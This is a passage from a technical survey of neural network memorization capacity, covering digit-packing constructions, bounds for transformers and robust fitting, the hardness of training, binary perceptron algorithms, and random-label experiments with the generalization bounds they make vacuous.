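The same comparison works for networks of limited depth. Vardi and colleagues split the data into N/L² subsets of L² points and fit each subset with a narrow subnetwork about L layers deep. Each subnetwork outputs zero for points outside its own subset, so the subnetworks can run in parallel and the output layer can add their results. Together they have about N/L weights, which matches Bartlett and colleagues' bound for networks with L layers, again up to logarithmic factors.

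A similar construction works when each weight is limited to about B bits. It splits the data into N/B² subsets of B² points, fits each subset with about B weights, and chains the subnetworks one after another, using about N/B weights in total. For a million points, ignoring constants and logarithms, 10-bit weights require 100,000 weights, 100-bit weights require 10,000, and 1,000-bit weights require 1,000. All three networks contain a million bits, one for each two-way label, which is the minimum by the bit-counting limit. Making the weights longer than √N bits doesn't reduce their number further, because the VC bound requires about √N weights at any precision.

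The network stores more than N bits because it has to keep the addresses as well as the labels. In the million-point example, Yang and Yang's version stores 54 digits of address and 2 digits of label for each point. This overhead grows with the logarithm of N and is one of the logarithmic factors in the theorem.

### Separation and Sontag's theorem

Fitting N points with √N weights is compatible with Sontag's theorem if the points have a minimum separation, because the theorem relies on pairs of points with opposite labels that can be arbitrarily close together.

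In the digit-packing network, the separation δ determines the length of an address. Halving δ adds one binary digit to every address, along with the layers that read it. The number of digits and layers therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a dataset can contain quite close pairs without requiring a much larger network. But if δ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed network of this type can fit every dataset, because no fixed number of digits is enough.

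When δ shrinks exponentially with N, the addresses have on the order of N digits and the savings disappear. Siegel proved that no ReLU network can avoid this. Yang and Yang derived a version with explicit constants for networks with L hidden layers of h units. If such a network can memorize every set of N points between 0 and 1 separated by at least δ, and δ is below e^(−5hL), then h²L is at least N/32. A fully connected network has about h²L weights, so the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to N. The proof uses the fact that the network's output along a line has at most (h + 1)^L straight pieces, which limits how often the label can change.

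### Trading depth for width

Yang and Yang also showed how a network can be made wider and shallower without losing capacity. For points in a fixed number of dimensions with C classes, the width h and depth L of their networks satisfy

h²L²·log h ≤ c·N·(log(1/δ) + log C)

for some constant c. Without the constants and logarithms, the product hL is about √N. Since the number of weights is about h²L, it equals N/L, the same trade-off that Vardi and colleagues found for networks of limited depth. For a million points, a network 10 units wide and 100 layers deep would have about 10,000 weights. One that is 100 units wide and 10 layers deep would have about 100,000.

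A wider network needs fewer layers for two reasons. It can produce the long numbers for all the groups in fewer layers, which allows smaller groups, and it can read several digits at once. Each additional digit read per layer doubles the number of units needed, which is why the law contains only the logarithm of the width in addition to h²L².

Their lower bound is close to this. If 1/δ grows like a power of N, then h²L² must be at least of order N·log C/(log N + log C). When the number of classes C also grows like a power of N, this bound is of order N, and suitable networks achieve it. When C is fixed, the upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor.

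### Transformers and convolutional networks

Language models use transformers, which process sequences of tokens. Feed-forward layers process every token separately with the same weights, and self-attention layers combine information from different tokens. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* shows that the square-root law also holds for transformers. If each of N sequences has one label, as when a model predicts the next token, about √N weights are enough to memorize the labels, and sequence length has almost no effect on this number.

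The construction first turns each sequence into a single number. A feed-forward network assigns a value to every token, and one self-attention layer averages these values over the sequence. The values must give different sequences different averages. The counts of at most N distinct tokens are enough to tell N sequences apart, so the network only needs to assign suitable values to those tokens and zero to the rest. The network then combines the average with the last token and looks up the label with Vardi and colleagues' method.

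An ordinary feed-forward network would need at least d·n weights to take in a whole sequence, whereas the transformer reuses its weights for every token. Because averaging ignores word order, two sequences that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token must have the same label. The theorem also assumes that token vectors are either identical or at least δ apart. A table of learned token vectors would add weights in proportion to the size of the vocabulary.

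If every token has its own label, for nN labels in total, the construction needs about √(nN) weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 32,000 weights for a million sequences of 1,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for one label per sequence. The attention layer still only takes an average, so the extra weights go into the feed-forward layers that match each token to its label. The weights take close to nN bits in total, the minimum for binary labels.

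With one label per sequence, every transformer needs at least about √N weights. The corresponding lower bound for one label per token, about √(nN), has been proved only for transformers whose attention selects the highest-scoring token instead of blending all of them. Real transformers blend tokens using the softmax function, and it is not known whether they could use fewer weights.

Image classifiers often give the same output for a picture and a shifted copy of it. Such a network cannot fit different labels to the two, so its capacity must be measured on pictures that are not shifted copies of each other. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* constructs a network for this case whose size depends on how the classes are arranged instead of on the number of pictures. The construction covers each class with balls, which can be large far from the other class but must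 be small near the border. The number of balls and the shape of the data inside them determine the number of weights.

If the classes form a few well-separated clusters, this network can stay small however many pictures there are. With random labels, neighboring pictures often belong to different classes, so most balls can cover only a few pictures and the network can no longer stay small. The difference in size shows how much of a dataset a network has to store and how much it can get from the arrangement of the data.

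### The cost of robust fitting

A network that fits a data point exactly can still mislabel inputs very close to it. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count the weights a ReLU network needs if every input within a certain distance of a data point must receive that point's label. They express this distance as a fraction ρ of half the smallest gap between points with different labels. At ρ = 1, the balls around the closest two such points would touch, and no continuous network could separate them.

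If ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), about √N weights are enough, as they are without a margin. Above that, the number of weights in Kim and colleagues' constructions grows in proportion to N·d^(1/4)·√ρ until ρ reaches 1/(5√d). In this range, the network may mislabel an arbitrarily small share of each ball. For larger ρ, the number of weights grows in proportion to N·d²·ρ⁴.

For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the network needs about 100 weights when the margin is tiny, 10,000 at ρ = 0.1 and 6.25 million at ρ = 0.5. Gardner similarly calculated that a single threshold unit can fit fewer points when the margin is larger.

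The number of weights rises because of the projection that makes digit packing possible. Projecting points from d dimensions to m multiplies the distances between them by about √(m/d), but the balls around them keep their radius. On a single line, even fairly small balls would overlap. To keep the balls apart, m has to grow in proportion to ρ²d. A layer of that width has about ρ⁴d² weights, and the whole network has about N times as many.

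Kim and colleagues also proved that the first hidden layer must have at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) units for some datasets. For N = d + 1, their example gives the origin one label and the d points one unit along each axis the other label. A first layer with m units ignores a subspace of at least d − m dimensions. The squared distances from the d axis points to this subspace add up to at most m, so one of the points is within √(m/d) of it. If ρ were larger than this distance, the first layer could not distinguish some input in the ball around that point from some input in the ball around the origin, although the two need different labels. Therefore m must be at least ρ²d.

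A large gap remains between these lower bounds and the constructions. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions and ρ = 0.5, the lower bound is about 2,700 weights, while the construction uses 6.25 million.

### What the smallest networks do on new data

Networks built by digit packing do not generalize to inputs outside the dataset. In Yang and Yang's million-point network, the addresses are spread over a line about 10¹⁶ units long and each covers only a unit or two, so most new inputs match no stored address. For those inputs the network outputs 0, whatever the correct label is, even if a very similar input is in the dataset.

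Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, studied this problem for data drawn at random from a distribution with two classes a fixed distance apart. They proved that, for most such distributions and any number of samples, some network with about √N weights fits all the training data but has an accuracy of at most 51% on new data, barely better than guessing. They built this network by altering the digit-packing recipe to give wrong answers on as many unseen inputs as possible. A perfect fit at this size therefore doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new data, though other networks of the same size may do well.

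Yu and colleagues also showed that if a method never produces networks wider than some fixed limit, there is a distribution, with more inputs than that limit, on which its networks are at most 51% accurate. This applies to Vardi and colleagues' network, which is always 12 units wide.

Yu and colleagues showed that for each of these distributions, some fixed number of weights W is enough to fit a sample of any size, because the labels follow a pattern. If a network with at most W weights fits a sample somewhat larger than W², it will also be accurate on new data. The square appears because the VC dimension of a network with W weights can be as large as W², and a good fit is convincing evidence only when the sample is clearly larger than that. A network with about √N weights may have a VC dimension close to N, so its perfect fit to N points is no evidence that it has found the pattern.

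## When memorizing weights can be found efficiently

A proof that some setting of a network's weights fits a dataset does not always provide a fast way to find that setting. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every setting of n binary weights is not efficient, because there are 2^n of them. The number of points that efficient algorithms can fit is therefore a second kind of capacity, and it can be much lower than the number that some setting of the weights can fit.

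### Small networks that are hard to train

In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even for a network of three threshold units, two hidden and one output, deciding whether any weights fit a given dataset is NP-complete. No known polynomial-time method does this for every dataset, and finding one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

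Their proof turns an NP-complete coloring puzzle into a dataset. Given some elements and some groups of those elements, the task is to color each element red or blue so that no group has only one color. Each data point has one coordinate per element. The origin has label 1. Each group contributes a point with label 1, whose coordinates are 1 for the group's members and 0 elsewhere. Each element contributes a point with label 0, whose coordinates are 1 for that element and 0 elsewhere.

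Suppose that the output unit returns 1 only if both hidden units do, and that the network fits every label. At each element's point, at least one hidden unit must then output 0. Color the element red if the first unit outputs 0 there, and blue otherwise. No group can be all red. The first unit outputs 1 at the origin, so its bias b is at least 0. It outputs 0 at the point of every red element, so its weight on that element's input is below −b. For a group of k red elements, the unit's total at the group's point would be below −kb + b, which is at most 0, so the network would output 0 where the label is 1. The same argument rules out an all-blue group, so any weights that fit the data give a valid coloring. A valid coloring also gives weights that fit.

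If there are three elements and every pair forms a group, no coloring works, because two of the three must share a color. No network with this output rule can fit the seven corresponding points. But an output unit that returns 1 when either hidden unit does could fit them, with one hidden unit on when the coordinates add up to at most ½ and the other on when they add up to at least 1½. To rule this out, Blum and Rivest added a few more points that can be fit only by requiring both hidden units to be on.

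The difficulty comes from the number of inputs. With two inputs and 100 points, a threshold unit can produce at most 9,902 labelings by Cover's formula, so a computer can check all of the fewer than 100 million pairs of labelings for the two hidden units. With 100 inputs and 1,000 points, a single unit can produce about 10^140 labelings.

For ReLU networks with real-valued targets, exact training may be harder still. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues proved in 2022 that exact training is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. It is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. In their construction, the number of hidden units grows with the number of points. They also showed that some datasets of rational numbers can be fitted exactly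 only with irrational weights. Nobody can write out all the digits of such weights to check them, so the problem may lie outside the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions.

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a single hidden layer of two ReLU units can robustly fit a dataset, meaning that every input within a given distance of a data point receives that point's label. Their proof encodes logical formulas as datasets. The result does not follow from the hardness of ordinary fitting, because a network of a given size may be able to fit a dataset but not fit it robustly.

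They also noted that all known hardness results of this kind concern small networks, and they gave a polynomial-time construction for larger ones. It works for any distance μ below λ/2, where λ is the smallest distance between points with different labels and distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The construction builds a tower over each data point. The tower's height equals the point's label, a positive integer, at every input within μ of the point, then falls linearly and reaches zero by distance λ − μ. Any input within μ of a differently labeled point is at least λ − μ from the tower's own data point, so the tower's height there is zero. The network outputs the height of the tallest tower at each input.

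This takes (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 weights, or about 12 million for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. The problem is easy at that size but hard for a network with two hidden units, which would have about 200 weights.

### Why spare parameters help

Baum and others gave recipes for choosing a network's weights directly, but in practice gradient descent has to find them. We can study when it succeeds by looking at how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If training moves the weights slightly, from θ₀ to θ, the output at point i changes by approximately gᵢ·(θ − θ₀). Each entry of the vector gᵢ is the rate at which that output changes with one of the weights. These entries are called the point's gradient features.

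Fitting N targets then means solving N linear equations in W unknowns. If the N vectors gᵢ are linearly independent, which requires W ≥ N, a solution exists for any targets. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, describe this as the basis of neural tangent theory.

Gradient descent finds a solution of these equations by itself. Under squared error, each step changes the list r of the N errors to

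r − ηKr,

where η is the step size and K is the neural tangent kernel, an N × N table with entries gᵢ·gⱼ. The entry for points i and j shows how much correcting the output at one of them changes the output at the other. If the gradient features are independent, all eigenvalues of K are positive. With a small enough step size, every step then shrinks the errors by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the smallest eigenvalue. If ηλ is 0.01, for example, 1,000 steps reduce the errors to less than 0.005% of their initial size.

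The features are not independent in the two-unit ReLU network that gets stuck on the labels 0, 1, 0. Where it gets stuck, only the output bias affects the output, so all three points have the same features. Every entry of K is 1, and gradient descent can correct only the average error.

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the features for a unit's incoming weights are the input x times the unit's outgoing weight when the unit is on, and zeros when it is off. Since x has d entries, one unit's features can be linearly independent for at most d points. Different units switch on for different points, so the features of m units together can be independent for up to about md points. About N/d units may therefore be enough to memorize N points, roughly as many as in Baum's construction.

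The linear equations are approximate because the gradient features change as the weights move. The approximation is good in very wide networks, where thousands of units share each correction and each weight moves only a little.

### How many parameters gradient descent needs

The first proofs relied on enormous networks to guarantee that the weights move only slightly during training. In 2018, Du, Zhai and colleagues proved that gradient descent fits any labels with one hidden ReLU layer whose width grows like N⁶. For 1,000 points, that is 10^18 units, ignoring the other factors. Other early guarantees also required a number of units that was a large power of N.

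Later proofs quickly lowered the requirement. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduced it to roughly N² weights for well-spread data. According to Bubeck and colleagues, Daniely then proved that about N/d units are enough for random points with random labels, which makes the number of weights proportional to the number of points. Montanari and Zhong showed in 2020 that, for random points and one hidden layer, the smallest eigenvalue of K stays bounded away from zero once the weights outnumber the points by logarithmic factors, so the linearized network can fit arbitrary labels. In 2022, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli extended this kind of result to deep networks, which need roughly N weights and as few as about √N units.

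Bubeck and colleagues used the same kernel to fit arbitrary labels on well-spread points, but they added a few units at a time instead of training all of them together. Each round adds a small network f whose outputs correlate with the errors r that remain. Suppose that f·r is at least α|r|² and that |f|² is at most β|r|², for some constants α and β. Adding (α/β)·f to the model changes the squared error to

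|r|² − 2(α/β)·f·r + (α/β)²·|f|² ≤ (1 − α²/β)·|r|².

Each round therefore removes at least a fixed share of the squared error. With a constant number of ReLU units per round, the share is about d/N, so roughly (N/d)·ln(1/ε) units reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of its initial value. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, a round removes about 1%, ignoring constants. If the labels are +1 and −1, the total squared error starts at 10,000 and falls below 1 after about 920 rounds, so every output has the correct sign.

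All these guarantees hold only up to about one point per weight. That is the limit for any ReLU network with real-valued targets, but with binary labels the linearized argument can guarantee fewer points than a network can fit. For a perceptron with W weights, the argument finds a fit by solving the equations y·(w·x) = 1, which works for up to W points, half of the perceptron's capacity for random points.

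### An algorithm that sizes the network to the data

Guarantees that cover every labeling have to allow for the hardest ones. *Memorization With Neural Nets*, by Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, instead gives a polynomial-time algorithm that builds a network for a particular two-class dataset and makes it only as large as the arrangement of the classes requires.

The first layer consists of threshold units with random weights and biases. The algorithm keeps adding them until, for every pair of points from opposite classes, at least one unit is on for the second class's point and off for the first's. It then picks a point from the first class and counts how many of the units that are off at that point are on at each other point. This count is 0 at the chosen point and at least 1 at every point of the second class. The algorithm adds a second-layer unit that turns on when the count is below its minimum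 over the second class, so the unit responds to the chosen point and any others close enough to it, but never to the second class. The algorithm sets aside all the points that this unit covers, picks one of the remaining points of the first class, and repeats until none are left. The output layer adds up the second-layer units.

If the first layer is very wide, each second-layer unit responds inside a ball around its chosen point, and the ball extends to the nearest point of the other class. A few large balls can cover the parts of a class far from the border, while parts near the border need small ones. Dirksen and colleagues proved that the second layer needs no more units than there are balls in a suitable covering of the first class. The width of the first layer grows only logarithmically with the number of balls, but it also depends on the separation of the classes and the shape of the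 data inside the balls. Neither width depends directly on the number of points, N, but the running time grows roughly like N² because the algorithm checks every pair of points from opposite classes.

In experiments by Dirksen and colleagues, the network stopped growing on a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-circles, but only after about 800,000 samples. On handwritten digits, the second layer stopped growing when the task was to separate ones from nines, but kept growing almost in proportion to the number of images when it was to separate ones from eights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the second layer was very large compared with the number of images. They suggested that the datasets may be too small to show the full shape of the classes, or that noise makes the classes overlap.

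Random labels remove the structure that the algorithm depends on, and in the worst case each point needs its own ball. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, split evenly between classes that are at least 0.1 apart inside a ball of radius 1, the bound is then about 900,000 weights, ignoring constants, while Baum's construction needs 10,200. Structured data can also require one ball per point, for example when the two classes lie on parallel lines that are closer together than neighboring points on the same line. The algorithm then uses one second-layer unit per point of the first class, although a single threshold unit could separate the lines.

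### How close algorithms come to the binary perceptron's capacity

The gap between solutions that exist and solutions that algorithms can find has been studied most in the perceptron with weights of +1 and −1. Mathematicians have now proved that its capacity is 0.833 random points per weight. In 1998, Jeong Han Kim and James Roche gave the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee, which holds only up to 0.005 points per weight. Their algorithm sets the weights in blocks, giving each weight the sign that helps the majority of points, with points counted more heavily if their running totals are low.

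Li, Schramm and Zhou (2024), in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*, raised the guaranteed load to 0.1 with a two-stage algorithm. The first stage allows each weight to take any value between −1 and 1, and finds the weights that fit all the points and lie farthest in a random direction. This is a linear program, so it is easy to solve. The solution lies at a corner of the allowed region, where at least W of the constraints hold with equality. At most N of these concern data points, and the rest fix weights at exactly +1 or −1. At a load of 0.1, the first stage therefore fixes at least 90% of the weights.

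The second stage moves the remaining weights in small random steps. When a weight reaches +1 or −1, it stays there. When a point is about to get the wrong label, later steps go only in directions that don't affect that point. Both stages come from discrepancy theory, which studies how to divide items into two groups so that many given subsets are split almost evenly. Li and colleagues used a linear program first because they could calculate exactly how much room it leaves each point. The rounding that follows uses up some of this room.

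In August 2026, Jo and Lee more than tripled the guaranteed load, to 0.327, in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*. Their algorithm is online, meaning that it reads one coordinate of every point at a time and must choose the sign of the corresponding weight before reading the next coordinate.

If the signs were chosen at random, a point's stability would build up like a random walk and end as a standard normal variable, so half of the points would get the wrong label. By choosing each sign after seeing the coordinates, the algorithm can push the walks upward, but the total push is limited and must be shared among all the points. If we scale the push so that a constant push of 1 raises the final stability by 1, the mean squared push per point can be at most 2/(πα) at load α.

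Jo and Lee calculated how large the mean squared push must be for every walk to end above zero. If each walk's shortfall were known in advance, ½ would be enough, because this is the average squared shortfall in Gardner's formula. An online algorithm needs more because it also has to push walks that would have ended above zero anyway. Jo and Lee proved that the minimum for online algorithms is between 1.736 and 1.944. Setting 2/(πα) equal to these values gives loads of 0.367 and 0.327. No online algorithm succeeds reliably at loads above 0.367, however much computing time it uses, but Jo and Lee's algorithm does at loads below 0.327. It corrects the remaining shortfalls with the last few weights, and its running time is proportional to the size of the data.

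The limit of 0.367 does not apply to algorithms that can examine all the data before setting any weight. One such algorithm, a version of belief propagation, reaches a load of about 0.74 in simulations. It passes estimates of each weight's best sign back and forth between weights and data points, and gradually fixes the signs. Stojnic's range of 0.75 to 0.77 for the best known algorithms also rests on heuristics, none of which has been proven to work at such loads.

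| Result | Load | Points for 10,000 binary weights | Real-valued weights needed for as many points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Roche, proved | 0.005 | 50 | 25 |
| Li and colleagues, proved | 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Jo and Lee, proved, online | 0.327 | 3,274 | 1,637 |
| Upper limit for online algorithms | 0.367 | 3,666 | 1,833 |
| Best heuristics, in simulations | 0.77 | 7,700 | 3,850 |
| Capacity | 0.833 | 8,330 | 4,165 |

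### Isolated and clustered solutions

The gap may be related to how solutions are arranged. A 1989 calculation by Krauth and Mézard suggested that typical solutions of the binary perceptron lie far apart, and physicists later developed this into a more precise prediction called strong freezing. Gong and Li proved the prediction in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026). They showed that at every load, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows, all but a vanishing fraction of solutions differ from every other solution in at least a fixed share of the weights.

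Flipping one weight is likely to break a solution because some points have stabilities just above zero. With 10,000 weights and inputs of +1 and −1, one flip changes every stability by 0.02. If there are 5,000 points, about 80 of them have a stability below 0.02, by a rough estimate. The flip lowers the stability of about half of these, so we expect about 40 points to lose their labels. The chance that none does is about e^(−40), so there is almost certainly no other solution among all 10,000 single flips. Flipping k weights produces many more candidates, but it also changes the stabilities by about √k times as much. For k up to some small share of the weights, the effect of these larger changes outweighs the increase in candidates.

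The hard part of the proof was showing this for a typical solution of a typical dataset. The number of solutions is usually far below its average, so calculations based on the average do not apply to a typical dataset. Gong and Li avoided the problem by letting the number of points vary randomly. The numbers of points that rule out different sets of weight vectors are then independent, and each additional point can only remove solutions.

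Algorithms can find solutions to the binary perceptron even though its typical solutions are frozen, or isolated, at every load. This is unusual because an algorithm that improves its weights a few at a time would seem to have no chance of finding an isolated solution, and in several other problems with many random constraints, the known algorithms fail where solutions freeze.

Physicists' explanation is that efficient algorithms are drawn to rare dense regions, where many solutions lie close together. Abbe, Li and Sly proved in 2022 that at small loads, a cluster of solutions connected by single weight flips stretches almost all the way across the space of weights, and that an algorithm similar to Kim and Roche's finds solutions inside it. Gong and Li's theorem implies that such a cluster can contain only a tiny fraction of all solutions. Together with a result by Gong, Huang and colleagues,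 the theorem also implies that any reliable algorithm whose output barely changes when the data change slightly must find these rare solutions rather than typical ones.

If this explanation is correct, efficient algorithms should stop working where the dense regions break up, which calculations place at a load between 0.77 and 0.78. Stojnic used a separate method whose estimates start at the capacity of 0.833 and settle near 0.776, and he proposed 0.776 as the limit for efficient algorithms. This limit remains a conjecture, but it is just above the loads that the best heuristics reach.

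A similar gap appears in the symmetric binary perceptron, which accepts a point if the absolute value of its weighted sum, in the same units as the stability, is at most κ. For κ = 1, Stojnic's *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) estimated an algorithmic limit of about 1.6 points per weight, against a capacity of 1.816. By these estimates, efficient algorithms can reach about 88% of capacity in the symmetric model and 93% in the ordinary one.

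### How the margin changes the gap

With real-valued weights and a margin of zero or more, the solutions form a convex region, so linear or convex programming can efficiently find one whenever one exists.

A negative margin κ allows points to lie on the wrong side of the boundary by up to |κ|, which makes the problem non-convex. The average of two solutions is shorter than full length, and rescaling it to full length makes its negative stabilities more negative, so it may not be a solution. Montanari and colleagues studied this negative perceptron as the simplest model in which adding parameters turns a hard fitting problem into an easy one. It does not strictly memorize labels, because a point can count as fitted even when it is misclassified.

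Their algorithm allows weight vectors shorter than full length, including the zero vector, which meets every condition. It then picks a random direction and finds the allowed vector that extends farthest in that direction. If this vector has full length, it is a solution. They proved that the method works up to a load of exactly 1/Φ(κ), where Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below κ. As κ rises to 0, this load approaches 2, Cover's value. At κ = −1 it is 6.3 points per weight, while Gardner's formula gives an upper bound of 13.3 on the capacity. The linearized argument guarantees only one point per weight for either margin.

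For large negative margins, Montanari and colleagues proved that the capacity grows like ln|κ|/Φ(κ). This is ln|κ| times the estimate 1/Φ(κ), which comes from each point ruling out a fraction Φ(κ) of all weight vectors. The algorithm reaches only about 1/Φ(κ), so the ratio of capacity to the algorithm's load grows without limit, though extremely slowly. By these formulas, the ratio reaches two at κ ≈ −7.4, where the load exceeds ten trillion points per weight. Better algorithms may narrow the gap, since nobody has proved that 1/Φ(κ) is the limit for efficient methods.

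The gap between the capacity and the load an algorithm reaches is much wider when the weights are +1 and −1. Li and colleagues proved that the capacity grows like ln 2/Φ(κ), while their algorithm reaches loads of order 1/(κ²Φ(κ)). The ratio of the two is of order κ², which is 100 at κ = −10, where ln|κ| is only 2.3. Jo and Lee found that the exact online threshold grows in the same way as the load this algorithm reaches.

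Li and colleagues also gave evidence that the gap is real. They showed that, above a load of the order of (ln|κ|)²/(κ²Φ(κ)), solutions to slightly different versions of a dataset cannot be at certain distances from one another. An algorithm that responds smoothly to changes in the data would have to pass through those distances as the data change, so no such algorithm can succeed at these loads, though other kinds might.

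For large positive margins κ, the gap disappears even with binary weights, because both Li and colleagues' algorithm and the best online algorithm reach the capacity of about 2/(πκ²) to leading order. A perceptron with real-valued weights has a capacity of about 1/κ² at such margins, so restricting the weights to two values reduces the effective parameter count by only 36%. At a margin of zero the reduction is 58%, and it is larger for any efficient algorithm that falls short of the binary capacity of 0.833.

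### Counting only what an algorithm can reach

An effective parameter count based on capacity assumes that we can find the best weights. If we count only the points that a given algorithm can fit, the effective parameter count can depend on the algorithm. For example, a binary perceptron with 10,000 weights has the same effective size as a real-valued perceptron with 4,165 weights if we count every solution that exists, about 3,850 weights if we count only solutions that heuristics find, and 1,637 weights if we count only solutions that an algorithm has been proven to find.

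The reachable count can exceed the number of weights. Vardi and colleagues' digit-packing weights take little time to compute, because the recipe only projects the points, sorts them and writes down long numbers. If the weights are precise enough, a network built this way can fit far more labeled points than it has weights. The guarantees for gradient descent stop at about one point per weight. The hardness results do not contradict the recipe's efficiency, because they apply to a very small network fixed in advance, whereas the recipe sets the network's shape to suit the data.

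A count that depends on the best known algorithm also changes over time. Between 1998 and 2026, the guaranteed count for the binary perceptron with 10,000 weights rose from 25 to 1,637, although the model stayed the same. The online threshold is more stable because it limits every algorithm that sets weights in sequence, including those not yet invented. No exact threshold of this kind is known yet for gradient descent on networks with hidden layers, so researchers have to measure by experiment how many points those networks can learn.

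## Training ordinary networks on random labels

The best-known test of what gradient descent can memorize is to give every training image a random label and train as usual. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran this test on standard image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), and the classifiers fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

The result made it hard to keep explaining the success of very large networks by supposing that training reaches only a small part of what their weights can express. The paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2017, a leading machine learning conference, and its summary review called it "definitely groundbreaking work", according to Hartford's presentation, also titled *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) credits the paper with sharpening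 an old puzzle and prompting a large research effort.

### The experiment

Most of the tests used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same filters across the whole image. They also trained fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units. All of these networks had 24 to 35 weights per training image.

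Zhang and colleagues trained networks on true labels, random labels, and partly corrupted labels, where each image had a fixed chance of receiving a random class. In other runs, they altered the images instead, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffling each image differently, or replacing the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They used the same training settings throughout.

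The table shows results without regularizers, which are techniques meant to prevent overfitting. Batch normalization rescales the signals between layers during training.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100% | 10.1% | 82.0% |
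| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

When the training labels are random, no network can do better on new images than guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily toward 90% as the corruption increased. They therefore learned the pattern that remained in the labels while memorizing the corrupted ones.

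Inception also fitted the altered images. It began to fit random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggested that noise images lie farther apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give them different labels. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without tuning for the task.

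Zhang and colleagues reported that random labels took longer to fit than true labels, but only by a "small constant factor". With random labels, the loss stayed high for a while and then fell quickly. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) measured the delay more closely by counting how many times a convolutional network had to see each image in subsets of CIFAR-10 before it reached 95% training accuracy. With a fixed batch size, the count was close to a + b/N, where N is the number of training images. The value of a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was about 75,000 for all three. For 50,000 images, that is about 12 passes with true labels and 36 with random ones.

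Attri and Guth found it surprising that the number of passes falls as N grows even when the labels share no pattern. One possible explanation, from multiplying the formula by N, is that training takes about 75,000 image presentations whatever the dataset size, plus a fixed number per image. A larger dataset spreads those 75,000 presentations over more images. However, the formula only summarizes single runs, and the advantage of larger datasets shrank or disappeared when Attri and Guth increased the batch size along with the dataset.

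### What regularizers changed

Zhang and colleagues tested the regularizers weight decay, data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images, such as random crops), and dropout (switching off random units during training). On CIFAR-10 with true labels, removing augmentation and weight decay lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, removing all three lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, but augmentation alone restored 13 of the 18 points lost.

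Regularizers did not reliably prevent memorization either. The ImageNet network fitted 91.2% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the Inception and fully connected networks still fitted all the random labels, but AlexNet failed to fit them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularizers can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data.

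### Rademacher complexity and vacuous bounds

These experiments come close to measuring a standard quantity in learning theory. Rademacher complexity is the ability of a class of functions to fit random signs. For N fixed points x₁, …, x_N and functions h with outputs +1 or −1, it is

R = average over random signs σ of the largest value, over all h in the class, of (1/N) · Σ σᵢh(xᵢ).

Each term is +1 if h matches the sign and −1 otherwise, so the sum divided by N equals 1 minus twice the error rate. R is therefore 1 if the class can fit every pattern of signs, and close to 0 if even its best function does little better than guessing.

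A standard theorem turns R into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + R + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

For N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.8 percentage points. A conic in the plane has six coefficients, and the class of conics can produce about e⁵⁰ labelings of 50,000 points. A class that can produce M labelings has R of at most √(2·ln M/N), which is 4.5% for conics. A conic's error on new points is therefore at most 6.3 percentage points above its training error.

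For a network that fits all random labels, R is about 1. Even with a training error of zero, the guarantee is then

error on new data ≤ 0 + 100% + 1.8% = 101.8%.

Every classifier meets this guarantee, so the bound is vacuous.

Splitting the ten classes into two groups of five turns random labels into random signs. Changing one sign changes the best fit by at most 2/N, so the best fit varies little between random draws. A perfect fit on one draw of 50,000 signs is therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence, that R is at least 0.989.

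Bounds based on the VC dimension have the same problem. A perfect fit at the first attempt implies, again with 95% confidence, that the network can produce at least 5% of all labelings of the images. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, its VC dimension V is then at least about 24,800. One of Vapnik's bounds adds √((V·(ln(2N/V) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/N) to the training error, and for this V the added term is 109%.

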